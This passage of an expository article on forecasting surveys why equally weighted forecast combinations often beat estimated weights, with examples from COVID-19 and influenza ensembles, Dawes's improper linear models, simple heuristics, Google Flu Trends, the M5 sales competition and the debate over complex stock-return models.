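| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.964 | 1.188 | about 4 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.750 | 1 or 2 |

The formula is rough for samples as small as those in the last two rows, but a forecaster in those cases would need very little data to do better than equal weights. In the last row, the best combination gives the second forecast no weight, and weighting the two equally instead raises the variance by 75%. If the second forecast were any worse, its best weight would be negative. In general, the worse forecast's best weight is negative whenever the correlation between the errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger one.

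Professional forecasters also share many of their errors, because nobody foresees a sudden shock to the economy. Suppose such a shock adds 1 to the variance of both errors in the worked example. The gain from the best weight stays at 0.039, since the shock affects every weighted average equally. But the optimal variance rises from 0.871 to 1.871, and the loss from estimating the weight rises with it. The break-even point therefore moves from 22 past forecasts to about 48. When the outcome is harder to predict, estimated weights need more past forecasts to outperform equal weights.

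Elliott checked how alike forecasters are in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey about the US economy. Among 1,229 pairs of people forecasting real GDP, only one pair had negatively correlated errors, and the two forecasters in a pair usually had similar error variances. He suggests that poor forecasters tend to drop out.

With three or more forecasts, equal variances no longer guarantee that equal weights are best, because some errors may be more closely correlated than others. Elliott proved that, for forecasts with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights, equal weighting raises the error variance above its minimum by at most 11% with three forecasts and 25% with four. The three-forecast maximum occurs when two errors are uncorrelated and the third has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. The best combination then averages the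 first two forecasts and drops the third. If the first two errors have a correlation of 0.4, which is low for the survey, the increase is under 5%. Estimating the weights on three forecasts with n quarters of data raises the error variance by about 2/n, so it takes about 40 quarters for a 5% gain to offset the estimation error.

The possible loss grows with the number of forecasts. Elliott describes a case with ten forecasts where equal weights more than double the variance, because they give 60% of the weight to six forecasts that are effectively copies of each other. The other four have unrelated errors.

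To see how common large gains are, Elliott and Liao then drew correlations at random, subject to the same restrictions, and found that the large majority of gains were below 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 past observations, nearly all the gains were smaller than the expected loss of accuracy from estimating the weights. With 200 observations, 90% were.

These results depend heavily on ruling out negative weights. In one simulation with four forecasts and 100 observations, estimated weights had a mean squared error of 1.56, against 1.53 for the plain average. When Elliott and Liao allowed the optimal weights to be negative, estimated weights did better, with an error of 1.52 against 1.58. The survey data support the restrictions on variances and correlations, but Elliott justifies ruling out negative weights partly by the good record of averaging, which is what needs explaining.

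The survey forecasts offer a more direct test. Elliott formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had at least 15 quarters in common, estimated weights on the first two-thirds of each group's record, and tested them on the rest. The plain average beat the estimated weights in 64% of the groups. Elliott and Liao required more than 40 quarters in common, which left 6,648 groups, and the average won in only about half of them. The average's lead therefore disappeared with longer records, as we would expect if the lead came from error in estimating the weights. The groups overlap, so this evidence is weaker than their number suggests.

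Equal weights do worst when some forecasts should get no weight at all, so Elliott also tried averaging only a subset. His method computes the average of every subset of two or more forecasts and keeps the average with the smallest past error. On the survey data, it beat estimated weights about as often as the plain average did. It was also less risky, coming last of the three methods in 12% of groups, compared with 29% for the plain average and 59% for estimated weights.

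### Disputes over the explanation

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes that noisy weights are the main cause of the puzzle. It examines the standard tests of whether one forecast is more accurate than another. When both combinations use the same underlying models, estimating the weights adds almost no sampling variability to the test statistic. The variability of the models themselves is so much larger than the effect of the weights that a test can separate two combinations only if their weights are surprisingly different.

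Suppose the forecaster in the worked example knows the best weight of 0.68 exactly and compares it with equal weights on new data. If the errors are normal and independent, it takes about 350 forecasts for the expected difference in squared error to reach two standard errors. That is nearly ninety years of quarterly data, and many published comparisons are much shorter. Weak tests can't be the full explanation, though, because estimated weights would then come out ahead about as often as the average does.

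Unstable weights are another possible explanation. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reviews work on structural breaks, which are lasting changes in how the economy behaves. After a break, the weights that were best in the past may no longer be best, and a longer record doesn't solve the problem. The paper also covers the idea that many forecasts are weak. If none of them predicts much, the best weights are close to equal anyway.

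Newer methods have not settled the choice between equal and estimated weights. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network to produce the combined forecast directly, without first making separate forecasts and estimating weights for them. The network combines two standard families of time-series models, ARIMA and exponential smoothing. On a public archive of time series, it beat versions restricted to one family on almost every dataset, as well as the best models in the archive's own benchmark. But it beat a plain average of the two restricted versions in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset, so most of the benefit evidently came from using both families rather than from how the network combined them.

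*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) combined weather forecasts of how long it will be until an event happens, using systems that forecast different distances ahead. Fixed equal weights did worse than most of the estimated combinations, both in simulations and on real data. In some of the simulated settings, though, more complicated combination methods generally did worse than simpler ones.

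Averaging also dilutes forecasters' private information, and no choice of weights can fix this. Wallis considers forecasters who share some public information and each know something private. The average keeps the public part in full because every forecast contains it, but divides each private part by the number of forecasters because only one forecast contains it. The remedy is to move the average further from what the public information alone would predict. Wallis describes how Christopher Crowe applied this to published averages of growth forecasts for 38 countries. Crowe estimated a correction from 1989 to 2006 data and found that it would have cut the typical error by about 5% in 2007 and 2008. Two years is a short test, but the result suggests that it is sometimes easier to use data to improve an average than to replace it.

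### COVID-19 forecasts in the United States

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams and combined them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based its official forecasts on the result, so the choice of weights affected official advice. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) compared ways of combining these forecasts in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, using only the data available at the time of each forecast.

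The teams predicted reported cases and deaths in each state one to four weeks ahead. Each forecast was a set of quantiles, which are numbers that the outcome should stay below with stated probabilities. The untrained combinations gave every team equal weight and took either the mean or the median of the forecasts at each quantile. The trained combinations used only the ten teams with the best scores over the previous twelve weeks and gave more weight to the better scorers among them. The researchers controlled how much more with a single parameter that they re-estimated every week, and a value of zero gave all ten teams equal weight.

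From July 2020 to April 2021, while the researchers were developing the methods, the trained combinations were more accurate than the untrained ones for both cases and deaths. The researchers stopped changing the methods on May 3, 2021 and scored them on new forecasts until March 2022. In that period, the trained combinations were still better for deaths but worse for cases. The trained median's score for cases, measured in weekly cases, was worse than the untrained median's by about 2,400 on average.

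Ray and colleagues attribute the difference to how consistently the individual teams performed. Reported cases rise before deaths do, so a good model could predict turning points in deaths, and a few teams did this consistently. The trained combination gave those teams more weight and beat the untrained median nearly every week.

Cases had no comparable early signal. In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The trained combination had raised the model's weight just as its accuracy collapsed. Much the same happened with a different model during the Omicron wave in January 2022. The researchers calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight and found that one week's were only weakly related to the next week's.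 A longer record of past scores would not have removed this problem, because the best weights kept changing.

In January 2022 the researchers reran the trained median with a limit on any one team's share of the weight. Limits of 20% or 30% made the case forecasts much better, mostly near the peaks of waves. A limit of 10%, which amounts to equal weights on the top ten teams, didn't help. Like the ban on short sales in portfolios, the cap restrains the most extreme estimates and leaves the rest alone. The researchers chose the caps after seeing the data, so the measured improvement is probably too large.

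Equal weighting alone did not make a combination reliable. The equally weighted mean scored about as well as the median in most weeks but occasionally failed badly when one team submitted an extreme forecast. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a large batch of older deaths, and some models predicted that the spike would continue. One extreme forecast hardly changes a median. The Hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2020, adopted the trained median for deaths in November 2021, and added a 30% cap two months later.

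In a parallel test on 32 European countries, the trained methods did worse than the untrained median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best overall left many countries with few forecasts. Ray and colleagues suspect that including every model would have helped, but they did not test this.

The CDC has since repeated the comparison for influenza. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) took forecasts of hospital admissions from three seasons and built six trained combinations with a 30% cap, three means and three medians, with weights based on the previous two, four or six weeks. The table gives their scores for national admissions relative to the untrained median. A value below 1 means the trained version was better.

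| Trained combination | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At least one trained version beat the untrained median in every season, but nobody could have known in advance which one. The best version in 2023–24 lost to the untrained median the next season, and the best version in 2024–25 had been more than twice as bad as that median in 2022–23.

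Training helped more clearly in the forecasts for individual states and territories, where both two-week versions beat the untrained median in all three seasons, by 2% to 13%. Frutos and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the untrained median may be the better choice until some trained version beats it more consistently. Training is also harder in practice, because the set of submitted models changes from year to year. The CDC would have to estimate new weights each season and would have none for the first weeks.

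## Equal weights and single cues outside finance

Flu forecasts all predict the same quantity, so averaging them takes no preparation. Predicting a student's success at graduate school means combining test scores, grades and references, which come in different units and presumably differ in importance. In the 1970s, psychologists found that equal weights often predict about as well as fitted ones even with inputs like these.

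### Improper linear models

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a weighted sum of predictors "proper" if its weights give the best fit to data, as in regression. It is "improper" if the weights are chosen another way, such as by intuition, at random or by setting them all equal. To build an equal-weighted model, a forecaster chooses the predictors and gives each a sign so that higher values predict better outcomes. The forecaster then standardises each predictor, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and adds them up.

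Dawes compares two applicants, one with a score of 750 on the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test, and a grade average of 3.3, and the other with 680 and 3.7. If the raw numbers were added, the total would depend almost entirely on the test, because its scale is much larger. Among serious applicants, test scores run from about 500 to 800 and grades from 3.0 to 4.0. If the standard deviation is a quarter of each range, the first applicant leads by 0.9 standard deviations on the test and trails by 1.6 on grades, so the second ranks higher under equal weights.

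In 1974, Dawes and Corrigan collected five sets of human predictions and compared them with predictions made using equal weights and random weights. For the random weights, they fixed the signs in advance and drew 10,000 sets. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
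| First-year grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses, by experimental subjects | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Individually, only 5 of the 29 psychologists and none of the 80 Illinois students beat equal weights. The committee's figure is the least reliable because it covers only 23 students.

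People lose accuracy partly because they are inconsistent. When researchers replaced the judges with a linear model fitted to the judges' own predictions, the average correlation rose in all five cases, from 0.33 to 0.50 for the Illinois students. The model applies a judge's weights the same way every time. But these comparisons don't measure estimation error, because nobody had fitted weights to the outcomes. The right comparison for that is with a cross-validated regression, which is fitted on one part of the data and scored on another.

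| Prediction | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Cross-validated regression | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Dawes gives no cross-validated figure for the ellipse experiment, but we would learn little from one. The experimenters' formula treated size, eccentricity and grayness alike, so equal weights were the natural choice from the start.

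Equal weights therefore beat regression on two datasets out of three, which is little evidence for a well-known result. The pattern fits Dawes's rule of thumb that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor before it outperforms equal weights on new cases. The psychiatric data have 78 patients per predictor, and the grades data have nine students per predictor. For the faculty ratings, Dawes fitted the weights on half the students, or about 18 per predictor, which is borderline. A correlation measured on some 55 students has a standard error of about 0.1, so the gap between 0.48 and 0.38 could easily be due to chance.

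### When equal weights lose little

Different sets of positive weights tend to give similar predictions. If X and Y are standardised and uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. This rises to 0.93 if X and Y have a correlation of 0.5.

This similarity determines how much accuracy equal weights lose. The correlation of any weighted sum with the outcome equals the best sum's correlation with the outcome multiplied by the correlation between the two sums. In the grades data, equal weights kept 87% of the best correlation (0.60 out of 0.69), and regression kept 83%. Equal weights kept 89% and regression 70% for the faculty ratings, and 74% and 100% for the psychiatric patients. The best weights in hindsight fit some noise, so all these percentages are probably a little low.

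Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to estimate the loss from equal weights in general. He supposed that the true weights of k uncorrelated, standardised predictors are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and that the forecaster uses 0.5 for all of them. The expected loss is then k/48 of the outcome's variance, because the average squared error of each weight is 0.5²/12, or 1/48. Wainer mistakenly gave it as k/96. With three predictors, the loss is about 6% of the variance. The assumptions can't hold on average for more than three predictors, since four would explain more than 100% of the variance.

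Correlated predictors make equal weights safer. Suppose the true weights range from half their average to one and a half times their average. Equal weights then lose about 8% of the explained variance if the predictors are uncorrelated, but only about 2% if there are ten predictors with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair. Following the same logic, Wainer advises pointing every predictor in the right direction, dropping those whose direction is doubtful, and checking that the rest are positively correlated.

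Wainer also summarises a 1975 paper by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who found that equal weights often predict new cases better than regression and almost never do drastically worse. Equal weights aren't estimated from data, so outliers can't distort them. Einhorn and Hogarth made an exception for samples large enough to reject the hypothesis that the true weights are equal. Wainer thought that prediction rarely needs unequal weights even then. The psychiatric data support Einhorn and Hogarth's exception. With 861 patients, regression explained 21% of the variance and equal weights 12%, because the best weights on the 11 test scales were far from equal.

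Equal weights can also be used when there is no outcome to fit. In the 1970s, the Denver police and their critics disagreed about which bullet officers should use. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders, and weighted the three equally because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights. The city adopted the bullet that scored highest. The equal weights were a political compromise, so no later data could show them to be wrong. Their influence was also limited, because all but eight bullets were plainly inferior to some other bullet, and any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight.

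### Deciding on one predictor

Sometimes a single predictor is enough. Dawes mentions a study in which loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the time, and fitted linear models were right about 78% of the time. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, although Dawes picked it out after the results were known.

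Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, introduced a more systematic rule of this kind, take-the-best. It chooses which of two options has the higher value on some outcome:

1. For each predictor, take the past pairs in which the options differed on it, and count how often it pointed to the right one. This share is the predictor's validity.
2. Rank the predictors by validity.
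3. For a new pair, go down the list to the first predictor on which the options differ, and choose the option it favours.

Suppose league position has picked the winner of 75% of past football matches and home advantage 60%. Take-the-best picks the higher-placed team and uses home advantage only if the teams are level. Weaker predictors can't override a stronger one, however many there are. This is harmless if each predictor's true weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, as with weights of 4, 2 and 1 on yes-or-no predictors, because a weighted sum then makes the same choices.

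*How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1999) tested the rule on 20 datasets, with subjects such as house prices, school dropout rates and how long mammals sleep. It also tested tallying, a version of equal weighting that counts how many predictors favour each option. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) ran a similar contest on 63 datasets. Both studies trained each method on half the objects and tested it on the other half. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 50%.

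| Method | Czerlinski and colleagues, fit | Czerlinski and colleagues, new cases | Şimşek and Buckmann, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 77 | 68 | 74.7 |
| Decision tree fitted by computer | not tested | not tested | 74.6 |
| Take-the-best | 75 | 71 | 74.3 |
| Best single predictor | not tested | not tested | 73.4 |
| Tallying | 73 | 69 | 72.5 |

In the 1999 contest, regression fit best but predicted new cases less accurately than take-the-best and tallying. Its accuracy fell by nine points on new cases, while theirs fell by four. But the contest suited simple rules, because some datasets had very few objects and Czerlinski and colleagues had reduced every predictor to "high" or "low", which discards detail that a regression could use. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reran the 20 datasets with only 10 or 20 training pairs.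 Take-the-best beat ordinary regression on 18 of them, and tallying beat it on 11. On the house prices, take-the-best led with 20 training pairs but trailed with 100.

In the larger contest, where predictors kept their full detail, regression was slightly more accurate than take-the-best. Tallying came last, but it had generally been the most accurate method when there were only a few training pairs. The best single predictor came within 1.3 points of regression. Take-the-best gains little from its later predictors when the top one is a continuous quantity, because two options almost never tie on it.

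Şimşek and Buckmann also worked out why such rules need so little data. Tallying has to learn only each predictor's direction. If a predictor points the right way in 80% of pairs, one training pair gives the forecaster an 80% chance of getting its direction right, and new choices based on that pair are correct 68% of the time on average. With three training pairs, this rises to 74%, out of a maximum of 80%. A weak predictor's direction is much harder to learn, but getting it wrong also reduces accuracy less.

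The nine-month rule for spotting inactive customers also relies on a single predictor. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) recounts a test of the rule against a fitted statistical model. The rule misclassified 23% of an airline's customers, and the model misclassified 27%. For a clothing firm, the error rates were 17% for the rule and 25% for the model. The two had equal error at an online music shop.

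### Last week's flu and Google's search data

Katsikopoulos and colleagues' main test compared an even simpler rule with Google Flu Trends, which Google engineers built in 2008 and 2009 to estimate the share of US doctor visits due to flu from Google searches. The engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with official figures for 2007 and 2008. The model then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google enlarged it to about 160 variables, and it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google shut it down in 2015.

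The rival rule predicts that the share of visits that are flu-related this week will equal the share the CDC reported for last week. It has no fitted parameters. From March 2007 to August 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. A regression on last week's figure, with two parameters updated every week, did about as well as the rule.

Those results use the final official figures, which were not available at the time. Using the first published figures, for the weeks where they survive, Katsikopoulos and colleagues report average errors of 0.27 for the rule, 0.24 for the regression and 0.42 for Google. The regression's two fitted parameters therefore reduced the average error, although its error was larger than the rule's in the typical week.

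Simplicity alone does not explain the rule's success. Predicting the same figure as in the same week a year earlier also takes no fitted parameters, but its average error was 0.73, nearly twice Google's. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues that the key is how fast a method adapts. If the average level of flu suddenly jumps, a model fitted to the old level will be wrong by the size of the jump every week until someone notices, whereas the last-week rule is wrong once and then forecasts from the new level. The drawback of adapting this fast is that the rule carries last week's random noise into the forecast, which doubles the noise variance.

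Castle also points out that the rule can't cope with an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, its forecast is always half the true number. The obvious repair is to add part of the latest change:

forecast = last week + a × (last week − the week before)

Setting a to 0 gives the original rule, and setting it to 1 assumes that the latest change will repeat in full. *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) estimated a as 0.44 from three earlier years of data, which reduced the average error on the test years only slightly.

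Google's search data did contain useful information. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) combined Google Flu Trends with past official figures and recalibrated the combination as new data arrived. This was substantially more accurate than either source alone. Google's engineers could have corrected much of their model's error by checking it against the previous week's official figure.

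### Heuristics as infinitely strong priors

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argued from results like these that when less information or computation gives more accurate judgments, a mind would gain nothing from complex strategies even if they took no effort to use. Parpart and colleagues tried to refute this by showing that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases of regression with shrinkage.

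Their starting point is ridge regression, which picks the weights w that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression, and a larger θ pulls every weight further towards zero. In Bayesian terms, the penalty expresses a prior belief, held before seeing any data, that the weights are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation η. The value of θ is the noise variance divided by η², so a smaller η means a stronger prior and a larger θ.

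Parpart and colleagues then assume that the forecaster knows each predictor's sign, and cut off the half of the prior with the wrong sign. As η shrinks, the data matter less, and each weight's estimate approaches the mean of its half-normal prior, about 0.8η. The weights therefore become equal to one another as they approach zero. A choice between two options depends only on which has the larger sum, so the weights' common size is irrelevant and the regression turns into tallying.

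Take-the-best requires a different prior, which suppresses information about how the predictors overlap. At the limit of this prior, each predictor's weight depends only on its own validity. Basing the decision on the largest weighted predictor alone then gives take-the-best.

Models with priors of intermediate strength fall between ordinary regression and each heuristic. Parpart and colleagues tried about twenty strengths on the 20 datasets. For both kinds of prior, accuracy peaked at an intermediate strength on every dataset, and that strength was roughly the same with 10, 20 or 115 training pairs.

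This refutes the claim that ignoring information is the best policy in itself. It doesn't show that a forecaster with 10 observations can do better than tallying in practice, because Parpart and colleagues found the peak using accuracy on the test data. A forecaster would have to choose the shrinkage strength beforehand, and small samples give unreliable estimates of how much to shrink, as Riley and colleagues found with medical data. The peak's position is stable, so a strength that worked on earlier data from the same field might carry over.

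"Less is more" holds only in a narrower sense. When data are scarce, a rule that ignores information can beat a method that fits the data too closely, as ordinary regression often does. A method with a moderate prior would usually beat both, if the forecaster could find such a prior.

### Knowledge built into simple rules

Parpart and colleagues took the correct signs from the full datasets and supplied them to every model in advance. Even the version of regression with no shrinkage then beat tallying at every sample size, but the models had information that a real forecaster might lack. Tallying won some comparisons when both methods had to learn the signs from the data. Regression is prone to getting signs wrong in small samples because it tries to separate the effects of overlapping predictors.

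The same issue affects Dawes's comparison, because he fixed the signs of the equal weights in advance while the regressions had to estimate theirs. Some of the advantage of equal weights may therefore have come from knowing that better grades predict success, and a regression could have used that knowledge too.

Choosing the predictors takes still more knowledge. Dawes quotes a conclusion he had reached earlier with Corrigan, that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at" and then to know how to add. He illustrates it with a 1972 study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients survived, but the doctors knew what features to look for, and a regression on the features they recorded did predict survival.

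Google Flu Trends used data to choose its variables, and selecting 45 from 50 million queries leaves a lot of room for chance matches. Castle replies that strict statistical tests can control the problem. A test that admits one irrelevant variable in 10,000 would admit an average of only one from 10,000 candidates, but about 5,000 from 50 million.

A rule can also be simple to use without being simple to build. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) describes a decision tree for heart attack patients that asks at most three questions. A patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 91 is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient younger than 62.5 is at low risk, and an older one is at high risk only with an abnormally fast heartbeat. The tree classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods. A doctor can apply it in seconds, but Leo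 Breiman and his colleagues had to choose the three questions and two cut-offs using patient data, so each choice is subject to estimation error.

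## Where models with many parameters win

The M5 competition to forecast Walmart's sales is a clear counterexample to Green and Armstrong's 2015 claim that "complexity harms accuracy" whatever the forecasting method (quoted in Alroomi, Karamatzanis and Nikolopoulos, 2022). The two forecasting researchers generalised from results like most of those discussed so far, in which the fitted model had a short record of a single outcome.

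### Pooling thousands of sales records

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest in which teams forecast 28 days of unit sales for 3,049 products in ten stores. That made 30,490 series, or 42,840 with totals by product, department, store and state. Teams had more than five years of daily sales data, along with prices, holidays and the days on which shoppers could spend food benefits. The score gave more weight to products that brought in more money.

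The best benchmark was exponential smoothing, which averages a series' past values with more weight on recent ones. The winner, a South Korean undergraduate, YeonJun Im, had an error 22.4% lower. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat the benchmark, and more than half did worse than repeating the last observed value. The benchmark was easier to beat than the 7.5% suggests, because 2,939 teams stopped submitting before the final phase, but at most 16% of the remaining teams beat it.

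Im used LightGBM, which fits a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. These models have far more parameters than exponential smoothing, but Im trained each model on hundreds or thousands of products at once.

Pooling series provides more data for estimating each parameter. If m series of n observations each follow the same relationship and have independent noise, fitting one model to all of them reduces the error due to estimating p parameters from about pσ²/n to pσ²/(mn). The pooled model could therefore have m times as many parameters with the same estimation error. By the final phase, one product in one store had at most 1,941 daily sales figures, while all the products in that store together had up to 5.9 million.

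Pooling helps most with rare events. A single product's record contains at most six Super Bowls, too few to distinguish the game's effect from ordinary variation. A store's products together provide up to 18,000 product-days for those six Sundays. But a snowstorm that kept shoppers at home on one of them would affect sales across the store, and pooling couldn't average that out, so the gain is smaller than the count suggests.

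Products also differ, so fitting the same response to snacks and detergent would add bias. Trees limit this bias by splitting the data, for instance by department or price, and fitting a separate response to each part. The benchmark has only a few parameters per series, but it estimates them separately for 30,490 series, which at three each makes more than 91,000 parameters.

Makridakis and colleagues report that essentially all of the top 50 teams pooled series, although the researchers had descriptions of only 17 of the teams' methods. Adding data on promotions and special events to one version of exponential smoothing reduced its error by 5.7%.

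Im forecast each series by taking the plain average of six models. He built 220 models in all: two for each store, two for each product category within a store, and two for each department within a store. One model in each pair used its own forecasts as inputs for later days, which made it more accurate on average but less stable. The second- and third-placed teams also took plain averages, of five models and 43 neural networks respectively.

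The many-parameter models helped most in forecasting totals. The top 50 teams beat exponential smoothing by an average of 40% on Walmart's total sales, but by only about 3% on individual products, whose daily sales are mostly noise. When Makridakis and colleagues weighted every series equally in ranking the methods, exponential smoothing beat nine of the top 50 teams, including the runner-up.

Teams also made errors in choosing among models. 672 teams submitted at least one set of forecasts that would have beaten the benchmark, but 257 of them selected a different set for the final scoring.

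### Fitting 12,000 coefficients to 12 months

The sales forecasters had millions of observations. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that models with more parameters than observations also do better at predicting stock returns, where data are scarce. They forecast the US market's monthly return from 15 predictors, including dividend yields, inflation and the previous month's return. Their most complex model works like this:

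1. Multiply each predictor by a random number and add up the results.
2. Take the sine and cosine of a multiple of that sum, which gives two new features.
3. Repeat with fresh random numbers until there are 12,000 features.
4. Fit a coefficient for each feature to the last 12 months of returns.
5. Forecast next month's return and invest in the market in proportion to the forecast.

Twelve returns can't determine 12,000 coefficients, because infinitely many combinations fit them perfectly. Suppose one month of data has a return of 5% and two features with values 1 and 2. Coefficients of 5 and 0 fit exactly, and so do 1 and 2. Minimum-norm fitting picks the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is 1 and 2 (a sum of 5, compared with 25 for 5 and 0).

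Ridge regression penalizes large coefficients and doesn't require an exact fit. Setting the penalty's strength, θ, to 5 halves the coefficients to 0.5 and 1 and gives a fitted return of 2.5%. As θ approaches zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution, which is why researchers call the minimum-norm solution "ridgeless".

Adding a third feature with a value of 2 changes the minimum-norm coefficients to 0.56, 1.11 and 1.11, and the sum of their squares falls from 5 to 2.8. With more features, there are more ways to fit the same return exactly, so the smallest sum of squares that achieves an exact fit falls.

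### Double descent

This shrinking explains double descent, a pattern in which out-of-sample error rises steeply as the number of parameters (p) approaches the number of observations (n), then falls again as p grows past n. One example has 12 observations of pure noise with variance σ² = 1, and features that are useless, independent and normally distributed. With fewer than 11 parameters, least squares again adds an expected error of pσ²/(n − p − 1). With more than 13, minimum-norm fitting adds nσ²/(p − n − 1), the same formula with p and n swapped.

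| Parameters | Error added by fitting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 14 | 12 |
| 24 | 1.1 |
| 120 | 0.11 |
| 12,000 | 0.001 |

With exactly 12 parameters, only one set of coefficients fits the training data exactly, and it must reproduce all the noise, even if that requires very large coefficients. The model with 12,000 parameters also reproduces the noise in its training data, but its coefficients are so small that the noise hardly affects forecasts for new months. If the features were useful, the error would also fall at first as added parameters reduced bias, which is the first of the two descents.

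In this example, the second descent only brings the error back towards zero, the error of a model with no features, so falling error is not evidence that a large model has learned anything. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, found double descent in the stock market data with training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. A ridge regression with a huge penalty had a lower error than the minimum-norm fit at every number of features, and its forecasts nearly equaled the average return over the training window.

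### The dispute over the market-timing results

*The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) reports an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 for the strategy with 12,000 features. Its abnormal return, the part that market exposure doesn't explain, had a t-statistic of 2.9. The Sharpe ratio rose with the number of features, and Kelly recommends using as many as the computer can handle. AQR, the investment firm where he works, describes the gains from such models as "real but modest".

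Nagel (2025) argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that the model learned almost nothing from its 12 months of data. In the two-feature example, the coefficients were 1 and 2. If next month's features are 1 and 2 again, the forecast is 5%, the same as the past return. If they are 2 and −1, the forecast is zero. The forecast is the past return multiplied by a measure of similarity between the two months' features. With 12 months of data, the forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 past returns, and the weights depend on how closely each month's features resemble the current ones.

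Dividend yields and most of the other predictors change slowly, so the past month most similar to the present is usually the latest one. Recent returns therefore get the most weight, as in a momentum strategy, which bets that recent gains will continue. When the predictors are volatile, past months look less like the present and the weights shrink. The regression would produce this volatility-timed momentum strategy whether or not it made money.

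Nagel built a simple version by hand. It applies linearly declining weights to the last 12 returns, then divides the result by the recent variance of the predictors. Its abnormal return had a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the 12,000-feature strategy on the same data. The 2.4 is lower than Kelly's figure because Nagel didn't rescale returns by their recent volatility. After he controlled for the simple rule, the complex strategy's abnormal return fell by about two-thirds and was no longer significant.

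He then altered the data in two ways. First, he added an artificial component to the returns so that losses tended to follow gains. A model that learned from the data should have stopped betting on momentum, but this one kept doing so and lost money, with a t-statistic of −1.8. Second, he randomly flipped the signs of the predictors' monthly surprises, which destroyed much of the information in the predictors but preserved their persistence and volatility. The ratio of the strategy's abnormal return to its risk fell only from 0.26 to 0.23.

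The reported performance is also too good for such a short training window. Nagel calculated that if returns depended on 12,000 independent features, with as much noise as in Kelly and colleagues' numerical example, training on 12 months of data would give an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.02. Even without noise, the ratio would be only 0.10, because 12 months of data cover just 12 of the 12,000 dimensions in which the features can vary.

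Guo and colleagues trace the performance to an even simpler rule, the average return over the last 12 months. They added an intercept to the model and centred the features, which Kelly and colleagues had not done. These are the annual Sharpe ratios:

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Average of last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 |
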